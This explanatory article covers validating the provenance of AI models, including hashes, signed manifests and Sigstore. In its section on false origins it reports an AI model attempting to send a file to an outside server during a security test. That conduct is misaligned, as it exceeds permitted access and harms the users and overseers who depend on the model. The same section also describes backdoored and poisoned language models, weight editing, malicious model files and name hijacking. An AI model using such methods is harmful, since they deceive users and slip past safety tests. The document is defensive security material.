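# Validating model provenance: checking where a trained model's weights and metadata came from

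## What a model consists of, and what can be claimed about its origin

Model provenance is the history of a trained AI model: who made it, which earlier model and data they used, how they made it, and what anyone has changed since. In the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) use "provenance" more narrowly to mean the document that records this history. Validating a model's provenance means checking its stated history against evidence.

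Most people who use a model did not train it. Developers publish trained models on model hubs, online services from which others download them. Hugging Face, the main hub, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for comparing models' weights. When Google announced a software library for signing models, it described the usual route into a product: one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a task, and a third builds it into an application. The three teams may work for different companies. Each receiving team gets a set of files and a description of them, and has to either check the description or trust it.

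### What is in the download

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, stored in large tables called tensors. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files*, a page in the documentation of a language-model toolkit, lists one copy of a Meta model with eight billion weights. The weights are split across four files, called shards, of 4.6, 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 GB, and a small index file records which shard holds each tensor. The other files are much smaller and include a 654-byte configuration file, some tokenizer files of a few megabytes, a README, a licence and a usage policy. The copy also contains a log left by the download program wget and a file with a mangled name that is apparently a duplicate of one tokenizer file. Stray files like these accumulate as people pass copies on, so two repositories can hold identical weights but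 different sets of files.

The shards here use the safetensors format. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The tensors' values come after the header. A program can therefore list a model's tensors after reading a few kilobytes. None of those header entries records who trained the model.

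According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (Wu, 2026), the configuration file for a common architecture holds a type name and some sizes, such as 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while the program that computes the answers comes from a library on the user's own machine. For an unusual architecture, the repository can include its own Python files, which the user's computer downloads and runs if the user agrees to trust remote code. Changing the code or the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads, makes a different system even if the weights stay the same, so a statement about origin has to cover the whole set of files.

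The README usually serves as the model card, the developer's own account of what the model is and how it was made. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* recommends writing a model card but does not require one, and authors may leave out any section.

During a long training run, developers save the weights at intervals so that they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the published model is normally one of these or made from one. After release, the publisher can upload new files under the same name. Hugging Face lets users load a model by branch, tag or commit hash, but only the commit hash always points to the same files.

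### How developers make one model from another

Training a large model from nothing costs so much that developers frequently start from an existing one. They have several ways of doing so.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and continues training on new data, typically a much smaller set. Chaudhuri and colleagues reserve the word for a procedure that freezes most of the weights and updates only those used in the last few computations, but many developers now also use it when every weight changes slightly.

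An adapter stores changes to a model separately and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA, the most common method, uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices, and training adjusts only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of width 16 for that matrix has about 131,000. An adapter is useless without its base model, which is why *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, says publishers should document the exact base model and revision. A developer can also add BA to W permanently and publish the result as an ordinary full-size model.

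Merging can also mean combining several models of the same shape by arithmetic on their weights, which requires no training. One popular method takes a base B and two fine-tuned versions of it, W₁ and W₂, and computes B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B). With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.3, the result is 0.5W₁ + 0.3W₂ + 0.2B. Bin Adil and Aamir note that all the mainstream methods are weighted sums like this one, or nearly so.

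Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each, so the model takes less memory and runs faster. A model with seven billion weights, such as Mistral-7B, takes roughly 15 GB at the usual precision. Bin Adil and Aamir examined a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B that took 4.4 GB. Chaudhuri and colleagues judge the lost precision too small to spoil predictions, which is too optimistic for the most aggressive quantization. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights, or whole layers, that contribute little.

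In distillation, the developer runs one model, the teacher, on many inputs and trains another, the student, to give the same outputs. The student can learn to match the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, or it can train on text the teacher wrote. Because the student learns only from these outputs and none of the teacher's weights are copied into it, the two models can differ in size and architecture, and the student's developer doesn't need the teacher's files. The student picks up behaviour from the teacher, including ways of reasoning, habits of phrasing, and often mistakes.

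So a model's weights can come from one model and its behavior from another. *Stemma* (2026) tests a method of tracing models on 56 public checkpoints, one of which is named "mistral7b-distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b". Going by the name, its weights started as those of Mistral's seven-billion-weight model, and it learned from a larger Qwen model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1. In this subject, "descent" refers only to the weights, so this model would descend from Mistral's.

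The public label on a model may not show whether the uploader copied another model's weights or imitated its answers. A model card on Hugging Face can name a parent model in its base_model field. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four possible relations to that parent: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. The hub infers the relation or the uploader sets it. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's answers, is not on the list. Yet *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which used the field to collect pairs of related models, counted distillation among the kinds of derivation that the field covers. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that over 60% of models on the hub document no parent.

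### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an internal Google catalogue that stores a hash for every model and dataset, using the SHA-256 function, which always outputs 256 bits. The same file always gives the same value, changing one bit gives a very different value, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. Two people can therefore check whether their 15 GB downloads are identical by comparing 64 characters. A hash shows only whether files are identical, so neither a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model nor an unrelated model will match the original, and comparing hashes does not show which is closer to it.

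Since a model has many files, its publisher can hash each one and collect the values in a manifest. Hashing the manifest then gives a single value for the whole model.

On its own, this protects a user more against accidents than against attackers, because anyone able to replace a file on a server can usually replace the hash displayed next to it. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if the manifest is unchanged and the signer held the private key. Linking the key to a named company takes a further step, which signing formats handle differently.

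Integrity, authenticity and provenance are easily confused. Integrity means that a model's bytes are the same as at some earlier moment, authenticity means that a particular party published them, and provenance concerns how the model came to exist. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project on AI security, an integrity claim ties a model to a hash, while a provenance claim ties it to a process and that process's inputs. Both claims end with "as attested by identity A". A signature makes A's statement tamper-evident and attributable, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. The coalition advises withdrawing trust from A if A turns out to have lied.

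Suppose someone downloads an open model, renames it, announces it as their own work and signs the files. Users receive exactly the files this person released and can prove who released them, so integrity and authenticity hold, but the claim about the model's origin is false. Google (2023) noted that a signature cannot settle every question a user has about a model, and that settling more of them requires a signed record of how the software was produced, which is a type of attestation.

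A signature, even an honest one, covers a model only as it was at the moment of signing. Chaudhuri and colleagues separate the trainer, who launches the training job, from the publisher, who uploads the resulting model, and they allow for a trainer who does not trust the publisher or the storage in between. An insider could alter the weights after training and before release, and the publisher's signature would then cover the altered version.

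### Seven claims about one model

An invented example shows what a model's description can claim. Alder Lab trains Heron-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and uploads it to a model hub. Pellworth, a small software firm, downloads it, trains a LoRA adapter on 60,000 questions and answers about tenancy law, merges the adapter into the weights and quantizes the result to 4 bits. It uploads the files as Heron-Tenancy-8B-Q4 and also sells access to the model through a web service. Pellworth's model card and terms of service together make seven claims.

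| Subject of the claim | What Pellworth states |
|---|---|
| Files | The downloaded files are, byte for byte, the ones released as version 1.2. |
| Publisher | Pellworth released them, and not someone using its name. |
| Process | Pellworth ran three passes of LoRA training, added the adapter into the weights, then quantized to 4 bits, with the software versions listed. |
| Descent | The weights come from Heron-8B, at a stated commit of Alder Lab's repository. |
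| Training data | Pellworth trained on 60,000 questions and answers and used no client files. |
| Hardware | The fine-tuning ran on eight rented graphics processors in one data centre. |
| Hosted model | The web service answers with Heron-Tenancy-8B-Q4, version 1.2. |

Most of these correspond to questions that Chaudhuri and colleagues want an organisation to be able to answer about any model in production, such as who created it, which system trained it, on what data, and whether anyone has changed it since publication. The claim about the hosted service is an addition, and concerns what runs on Pellworth's machines each time a customer sends a question. The customer never receives a file. If Pellworth served the unquantized version, the model would have the same ancestry and training, but the claim would still be false.

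A claim about a model's descent can also be true when the account of its process is incomplete. If Pellworth had started from a stranger's altered copy of Heron-8B, its model would still descend from Heron-8B, but the account of the process would leave out a step, perhaps the one that mattered. More steps can go missing when several generations separate a model from its oldest ancestor.

The data claim covers only the 60,000 examples, which shaped the model far less than Alder Lab's much larger training set did. Pellworth can only repeat what Alder Lab disclosed about that set, and a firm in Pellworth's position would often find little to repeat. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025.

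Any signature that Alder Lab made for Heron-8B does not cover Heron-Tenancy, because Pellworth's processing changed the bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks for a new signature after every such transformation. Another group may also redistribute Pellworth's model. Longpre and colleagues report that three groups that repackage and quantize other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year of their data. A user who gets Heron-Tenancy from such a group depends on it to pass on a description that originated with Alder Lab and Pellworth.

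### Four kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can support each of the seven claims, and every kind can support the claim of descent from Heron-8B.

Declared evidence is an unsupported statement about a model's origin, as when Pellworth fills in the base_model field and writes a sentence in the model card. Such a statement takes almost no effort to produce, and if it is false, a checker can't tell from the statement alone whether it is an honest mistake or a lie. The checker can still use it to decide which hypothesis to test.

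Signed evidence is a statement with a signature that shows whose key signed it and that nobody has edited it since. For example, Pellworth could sign an attestation naming the commit of Heron-8B that it started from. A machine can also sign, as when a chip signs a report on the software it is running. Chaudhuri and colleagues count a provenance record as useful for security only if a trusted system, isolated from interference, generates it during the artifact's build and a signature then protects it. If Pellworth typed up a record and signed it a month later, the signature would make the record easier to attribute but no more likely to be true.

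Inferred evidence comes from measuring the model itself. An analyst can compare the weights of Heron-Tenancy with those of Heron-8B and of unrelated models. An analyst who can only query the models can compare their answers instead. Pellworth does not have to cooperate or know about the comparison. The result is a matter of degree, and its strength depends on how similar unrelated models usually are. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model, and it prints the scores of unrelated pairs next to the result.

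Recomputed evidence comes from repeating a step and comparing the outcome. The simplest case is recomputing a hash. A more ambitious checker could ask Pellworth for the unquantized weights, run the same quantization software with the same settings, and check whether the output matches the published files. A match would confirm the quantization but not the fine-tuning from Heron-8B. To confirm the fine-tuning, the checker would need the data, the code, comparable hardware and a full list of what Pellworth did. That list may not exist, since Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training often proceeds by improvised steps that no central configuration records.

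## How a model's stated origin turns out to be false

Many people handle a model between its first training run and a user's machine, and its description can become false at any stage. Someone can imitate the publisher's name, swap a file on the hub, hide a program in a file, change the weights, leave a step out of the model card or interfere with the training. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this supply chain carries significant risks for users of open models, and that attackers have already exploited some of these risks.

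### Look-alike and re-registered names

In May 2026 a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. The uploader of the repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copied card differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script printed what looked like a training run, then fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The function that fetched this program had a name suggesting that it verified checksums.

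The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

An account called Open-OSS published the files, so the attacker did not have to forge a signature or break into an account. A signature from Open-OSS would have verified. The victims mistook Open-OSS for OpenAI, and they could have caught the error only by checking the account name against another source, such as OpenAI's website. Hashes would have helped even less, because the script fetched its program from an outside address and the attacker could replace that program at any time without changing a file in the repository.

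Users can also get a model from the wrong publisher when they spell the name correctly, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 demonstrated in *Model Namespace Reuse*. Hugging Face identifies a model by the owner's name and the model's name, and when an owner deletes its account, anyone can register the owner's name again. Suppose Alder Lab deletes its account, and programs that load its model Heron-8B by name stop working. If a stranger then registers "Alder Lab" and uploads a model called Heron-8B, the programs start working again with the stranger's files.

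The problem is harder to notice after a sale. Suppose a larger company buys Alder Lab, moves Heron-8B to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model called Heron-8B, the redirect stops and those programs load the stranger's model.

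Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI listed Hugging Face models that Google had verified as deployable, but several of the owners' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that connected back to their servers. Deploying it on Vertex AI gave them access to the container that ran it. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This does little to protect the thousands of open-source projects in which the researchers found reusable model names, some of them in default settings that few people would check.

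### Files that change under the same name

Model hubs copy from one another. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano found several there with reusable names. A company that keeps an internal mirror of popular models runs a similar risk, because the mirror holds whatever the hub supplied on the day of copying and the company's developers may never look at the original page.

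The owner of a repository can also be the one who changes the files. A security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories on Hugging Face and found malware in five models advertised as "uncensored", according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary of a news report. An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, with the malware placed after the end of the model's data, where nothing would run it. Twelve days after the first upload, the account updated the chat template, a short piece of text in the file's header that formats conversations for the model. Applications that loaded the new template ran the malware, which sent saved browser passwords to an outside server and could record keystrokes.

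Testing the first version would have revealed no harmful activity, and the update kept the same model and publisher names. Recording an approval against a hash instead of the model's name would have prevented it from carrying over to the harmful version.

An intruder who controls a hub's servers could alter files without the publisher's involvement. After a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, a user can check a model file against a hash that the publisher or the user recorded before the intrusion and stored outside the hub. A hash stored only on the hub is not enough, because the intruder could have changed it too.

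### Harmful code in model files

Malware in a model file can act as soon as a user loads the file, even if the user never runs the model. Such malware usually uses pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can run any program the file's maker chose. Newer formats store a description of the model and its numbers, without executable instructions, and several software libraries advertise them as safe.

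Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, analyzed the loading functions of libraries that claim to restore a complete model securely from one file. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted file run arbitrary code. Some bypassed the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library whose files describe the model in JSON, a plain text data format. They conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. Formats that hold only weights give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the user must then separately obtain, and trust, the program that rebuilds the model.

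Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, lists suspicious modules in pickle files and uses two outside scanning services, while Kaggle does not publicly document any malware scanning of user-contributed models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, warn against treating a model hub's scan as a guarantee of safety.

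A model's stated origin can be true even if its files contain malware, as when Mir2k published its own files under its own name. The malware contradicts a claim about origin if someone inserted it after the release the user thinks they have, or if the publisher's account of how it made the files omits the step that added the malware.

### Altered weights

An attacker who changes only a model's weights adds no malicious code for a malware scanner to find. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise answered much as before. Mithril uploaded the edited model under the name EleuterAI, which drops the "h" from the real name, and called the demonstration PoisonGPT. On a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage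 points of the original's.

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked about the Moon landing. More recent demonstrations use a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid one in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, running inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in its input.

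AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase. The model recognises the situation from many small cues, so searching the training examples for a suspicious word would not reveal the backdoor. The researcher found such triggers harder to train, because the model can learn the wrong cue, but planted the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tuning run for each.

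An attacker also needs to change very little of the model. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in a memory table. The model uses the last few tokens it has read to look up entries in the table. A small set of other weights transforms those entries, and a gate controls how strongly the result is added to the rest of the computation. The attackers left the table unchanged and retrained only the weights that transform and gate its entries, which make up 0.019% of the model (32.8 million weights in six tensors).

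They then sent the model harmful requests from two standard collections, with and without the trigger, a meaningless string, and counted how often it gave a genuinely harmful answer. They trained a separate backdoored copy for each collection.

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
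| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

In a much smaller model built for the purpose, Fogel and colleagues also checked that the backdoor worked through the memory. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with the original ones, it succeeded 0.15% of the time, even though the rest of the model still received the trigger.

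Such an attack leaves most claims about a model true. The altered Qwen descends from Alibaba's model, and any test of descent would show this because more than 99.98% of its parameters are unchanged. The false claim is that these are the files Alibaba released. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that, before the model loads, compares the files with a manifest signed by the publisher. It accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. Checking only the memory table would have missed the attack, because every entry in the table was intact. The program cannot protect against a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

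### False and missing descriptions

HiddenLayer found six more repositories, under another account, with nearly the same harmful script. One was named as a Qwen model distilled from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, and another used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An uploader can claim any ancestry in a repository's name, and people who search for a well-known model will find the repository.

Incomplete descriptions are more common than malicious ones, and they can matter even when nobody meant harm. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken the safety behaviour its developer trained into it without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. If Pellworth's model card did not mention that Pellworth had merged an adapter into Heron-8B, a customer might rely on Alder Lab's safety tests, which no longer apply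 to the merged model. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

If a model's description is missing, a checker has nothing to refute. Most models on the hub have no documented parent, so a blank field does not by itself suggest that the uploader is hiding something.

### Compromised training

If an attacker tampers with a model before it is finished, the developer may unknowingly publish a false account of its origin. A small amount of tampering can be enough. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100,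 and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear controlled the training herself, so her result shows what a poisoned training set can do to a model, but not how easily an outsider could get one into a company's pipeline. It also does not show whether ten bad examples would work when mixed into Pellworth's 60,000. If they did, Pellworth's statement that its data consists only of questions and answers about tenancy law would be false, and Pellworth would not know.

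Meiklejohn and colleagues note that attackers can also compromise a model through training software with a known vulnerability. They propose that publishers use Sigstore, a system built to make the origin of open-source software transparent, to sign their models and prove properties of their training data. Signing would expose a model replaced after publication but not tampering inside the pipeline, and malicious software packages have appeared with valid provenance records.

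### Why testing a model's behaviour cannot replace a check of its origin

Testing a model may not reveal a backdoor to a buyer who can't verify where the model came from. In the experiment on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a buyer who ran the 115 HarmBench requests without the trigger would have seen one harmful answer from the backdoored model and two from the original, so the backdoored model would have looked slightly safer. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the backdoored copy trained on AdvBench got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

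A tester has little hope of guessing a trigger that the attacker chose at random. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight capital letters and digits, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take roughly 90 years.

Tests can also miss behaviour because it is rare. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October 2026 that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, and that it did this in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, and it takes about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that critics accused Cohere of steering the model towards the behaviour, that Cohere denies doing so in the original attempt, and that other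 researchers suspected the model had picked up the habit in training. No one suggested that the model came from anywhere other than Alibaba, so even a confirmed finding would not be evidence against its stated origin.

Specialised tools do better than ordinary tests at finding backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research behind a scanner for open models that works even when the trigger is unknown. The Russian security magazine Хакер explains the method in *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and feeds them back in. A real trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output much less varied. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, which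 makes the search far easier than guessing an exact string. But the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always leads to a predictable output. It would probably have more trouble finding a backdoor that reacts to a situation, like the one AISLE describes.

Even a perfect backdoor scanner would not show where a model came from. Microsoft notes that backdoor-like behaviour can result from accidents as well as attacks, and the original developer might have put a backdoor there deliberately. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in their guidance, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

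The table below matches each failure to the claims from Pellworth's list that it would make false. It omits the hardware claim and the claim about the hosted model because each can be false even when every file is genuine.

| Failure | Example | Claims it falsifies | Claims that can still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | Open-OSS posing as OpenAI | Publisher | Files, if the impostor reposts the real ones |
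| Re-registered name | Takeovers on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry | Publisher, files | None that depends on the old owner's word |
| File changed after release | Mir2k's updated chat template | Files | Publisher, descent |
| Harmful code in a file | Crafted files that defeat Keras's safe mode | Process, or files if someone added the code later | Publisher, descent |
| Altered weights | PoisonGPT, ProjectDiscovery's Qwen copy, BadEngram | Files, process | Descent |
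| False description | A repository name that invents a model's ancestry | Whichever claim it misstates, often descent | Files, publisher |
| Missing description | An empty base_model field | None, since nobody made the claim | Any claim that the publisher did make |
| Compromised training | Ten poisoned examples | Training data, process | Files, publisher, descent |

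## Checking that the files are the ones the developer published

Claims about a model's files and publisher are the easiest to settle, because checking a hash or a signature gives a yes-or-no result. Suppose Pellworth wants to confirm, before it trains anything, that its copy of Heron-8B is version 2 as Alder Lab released it. The copy has three weight shards of about 5.3 GB each, an index file, a configuration file and a tokenizer file.

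### The check in order

Pellworth first gets the expected hashes from a source other than the one that supplied the files, such as Alder Lab's website or a record Pellworth made when it approved version 2 some months ago. An attacker then has to compromise both sources.

Next, Pellworth hashes every file in the folder, including the small ones. It has to use the same hash function as Alder Lab. The standard signing library for models supports both SHA-256 and BLAKE2, which give unrelated values for the same file.

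The disk must contain every file on Alder Lab's list, each with the right hash, and no other files. Many checksum programs check only the listed files, so they don't detect extra ones.

A strict comparison also produces false alarms. The log that wget left in the copy of Meta's Llama model, for example, is harmless but would fail a strict check. IBM's *Signature verification*, a set of instructions for checking its Granite models, asks users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file and that Git has fetched the weights themselves. Git, the version-control program behind Hugging Face's repositories, can leave short text placeholders where the large files belong. IBM's command skips two items that Git uses for its own bookkeeping. Skipped items go unchecked, so the list of them should stay short.

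If Alder Lab signed its manifest, Pellworth then verifies the signature. Alder Lab can distribute the manifest with the model, because Pellworth only needs an independent source for who should have signed it. Pellworth can reuse that information for every later release, whereas it would have to get unsigned hashes from a trustworthy source each time.

Last, Pellworth checks that the signer is Alder Lab. This step is easy to skip because all the earlier ones succeed without it. The signature file usually carries the matching public key or certificate, and a program that uses that key will report a valid signature no matter who made it. Pellworth also has to learn from a source other than the download which key or account Alder Lab signs with. IBM, for example, gives Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the expected signer of its models. The model card is the most convenient place to look up such an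 address, but an impostor writes its own model card, as Open-OSS did when it posed as OpenAI.

Some verification commands require the user to name the expected signer, and others don't. The command IBM publishes requires the signer's address and identity provider, the login service that vouched for the address. The provider matters because another service might vouch for the same address without checking it properly. The commands that NVIDIA and the format's designers publish for certificates take only a certificate file, with no place for an expected name. This is safe if the certificate file belongs to the publisher alone. If it belongs to a commercial authority with thousands of customers, the command doesn't specify which customer to expect.

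The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signer's identity before checking the files' integrity. This order saves time because the identity check takes moments, while hashing a large model can take many minutes.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the main format for signed manifests. The library that implements it, model-signing, reached version 1.0 in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) reported that hubs at the time gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to train. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) announced the format as a standard that any software can implement.

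An OMS signature has four layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The innermost is the manifest, which lists the path and hash of each file.

The manifest is stored in a statement that uses in-toto, an open format for claims about software. An in-toto statement identifies its subjects by hash and contains a claim about them. Red Hat describes each model file as one of the subjects. The same structure can hold claims about how someone made a model, so the Coalition for Secure AI expects publishers to extend it later, for example with a model card.

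A signed envelope in the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format holds the statement and its signature together, so users don't have to match up two files.

The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed to verify the signature. The bundle includes the public key if the publisher signed with a plain key, or the chain of certificates leading up to an authority if they signed with a certificate. If they signed through Sigstore, a public signing service, it includes a certificate and the details of an entry in a transparency log.

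Signing produces a single JSON file, named model.sig by default, that sits beside the model. The designers kept the signature in a separate file because putting it inside the model would have meant changing every model format. The statement in the file is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone can read the list of files without installing the library. Red Hat shows how to decode it with two common command-line programs.

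Signing a list of hashes avoids problems with two simpler designs. If a publisher signs the whole model as one block, correcting a line in the configuration file means hashing all the weights again. If it signs each file separately, a user can end up with the weights of version 2 and the tokenizer of version 1, each with a valid signature. The signed list records which files belong together, and a program can still hash them in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that users can verify only the files they need, which helps when a repository holds the same weights in several formats. Users who do this must load only the files they checked.

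### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

The format is the same however the publisher signs, but the signing method affects what a checker has to know and what a thief can do.

| Method | What the checker needs beforehand | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key | Sign anything until every checker stops trusting the key |
| Self-signed certificate | The publisher's certificate | Sign anything until every checker stops trusting the certificate |
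| Certificate from an authority | The authority's root certificate and the name to expect | Sign anything until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
| Sigstore | The expected account and its identity provider | Do little with a stolen key, but sign freely from a stolen account, leaving entries in a public log |

A long-lived key is simple and works without a network, but its owner must guard it for years, and anyone who steals it can make signatures that look exactly like the owner's. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of this danger. Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that never releases it. *model-signing 1.1.1*, which describes a later version of the library, lists support for such devices.

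A certificate links a name to a key. With a self-signed certificate, the publisher vouches for its own name, so the certificate helps only people who already got it from a reliable source. Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models without a long-lived key. A developer logs in with an existing account, or the training job presents its own identity, and the identity provider issues a token. Sigstore's certificate authority uses the token to issue a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore's transparency log records the signature and certificate.

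A checker can verify the signature years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry is timestamped and the certificate only needs to have been valid at that time. The log also makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model quietly in the company's name, but only if someone monitors it. If a thief takes over Alder Lab's signing account, the thief's signatures will verify, and Alder Lab will find out only if it checks the log for entries under its own name.

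Sigstore also needs a network connection. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) recommends keys or certificates for systems that cannot reach the public service. OMS also accepts signatures from a private Sigstore installation, which suits a company that does not want a public record of every model it signs.

### Four changes to one model

Alder Lab signs Heron-8B through Sigstore with the address releases@alderlab.example. The manifest inside its signature might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

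```
config.json                         5b1e…c07a
model-00001-of-00003.safetensors    91d4…2f6b
model-00002-of-00003.safetensors    e83c…70d9
model-00003-of-00003.safetensors    0a77…b41e
model.safetensors.index.json        c2f5…981d
tokenizer.json                      476a…3ee0
```

First, a failing disk flips one bit in the middle shard. The file keeps its name and size, and the model would probably answer much as usual. However, the file's hash no longer begins with e83c, so the comparison fails. The signature still verifies because the manifest hasn't changed. A program that checked the signature but didn't hash the files would report success.

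Suppose the shards are intact but someone has added a file named chat_template.jinja. All six hashes match, the signature verifies and the signer is Alder Lab. Only comparing the folder with the list reveals the seventh file. That file could do harm, because some loading programs pick up a file just because it has an expected name, and the malicious update to Mir2k's models worked through a chat template. Removing a file also makes the check fail. When Red Hat's author signed a Granite model and then deleted its configuration file, verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch", although the signature was valid and the problem was the missing file. A user who gets that message should compare the hashes file by file before suspecting a forgery.

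A more careful attacker alters the middle shard and writes its new hash into the manifest. The files now match the manifest, but the signature check fails because Alder Lab's signature doesn't match the altered manifest.

Finally, an impostor opens an account called Alder-Labs, uploads altered weights, builds a correct manifest for them and signs it through Sigstore as releases@alder-labs.example. The weights match the manifest and the signature is valid, so the check fails only if Pellworth requires the signer to be releases@alderlab.example.

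| Change | Hashes of listed files | Folder against list | Signature | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flipped in a shard | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One file added | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Shard altered, manifest edited to match | Passes | Passes | Fails | No valid signer |
| Impostor signs under a similar name | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

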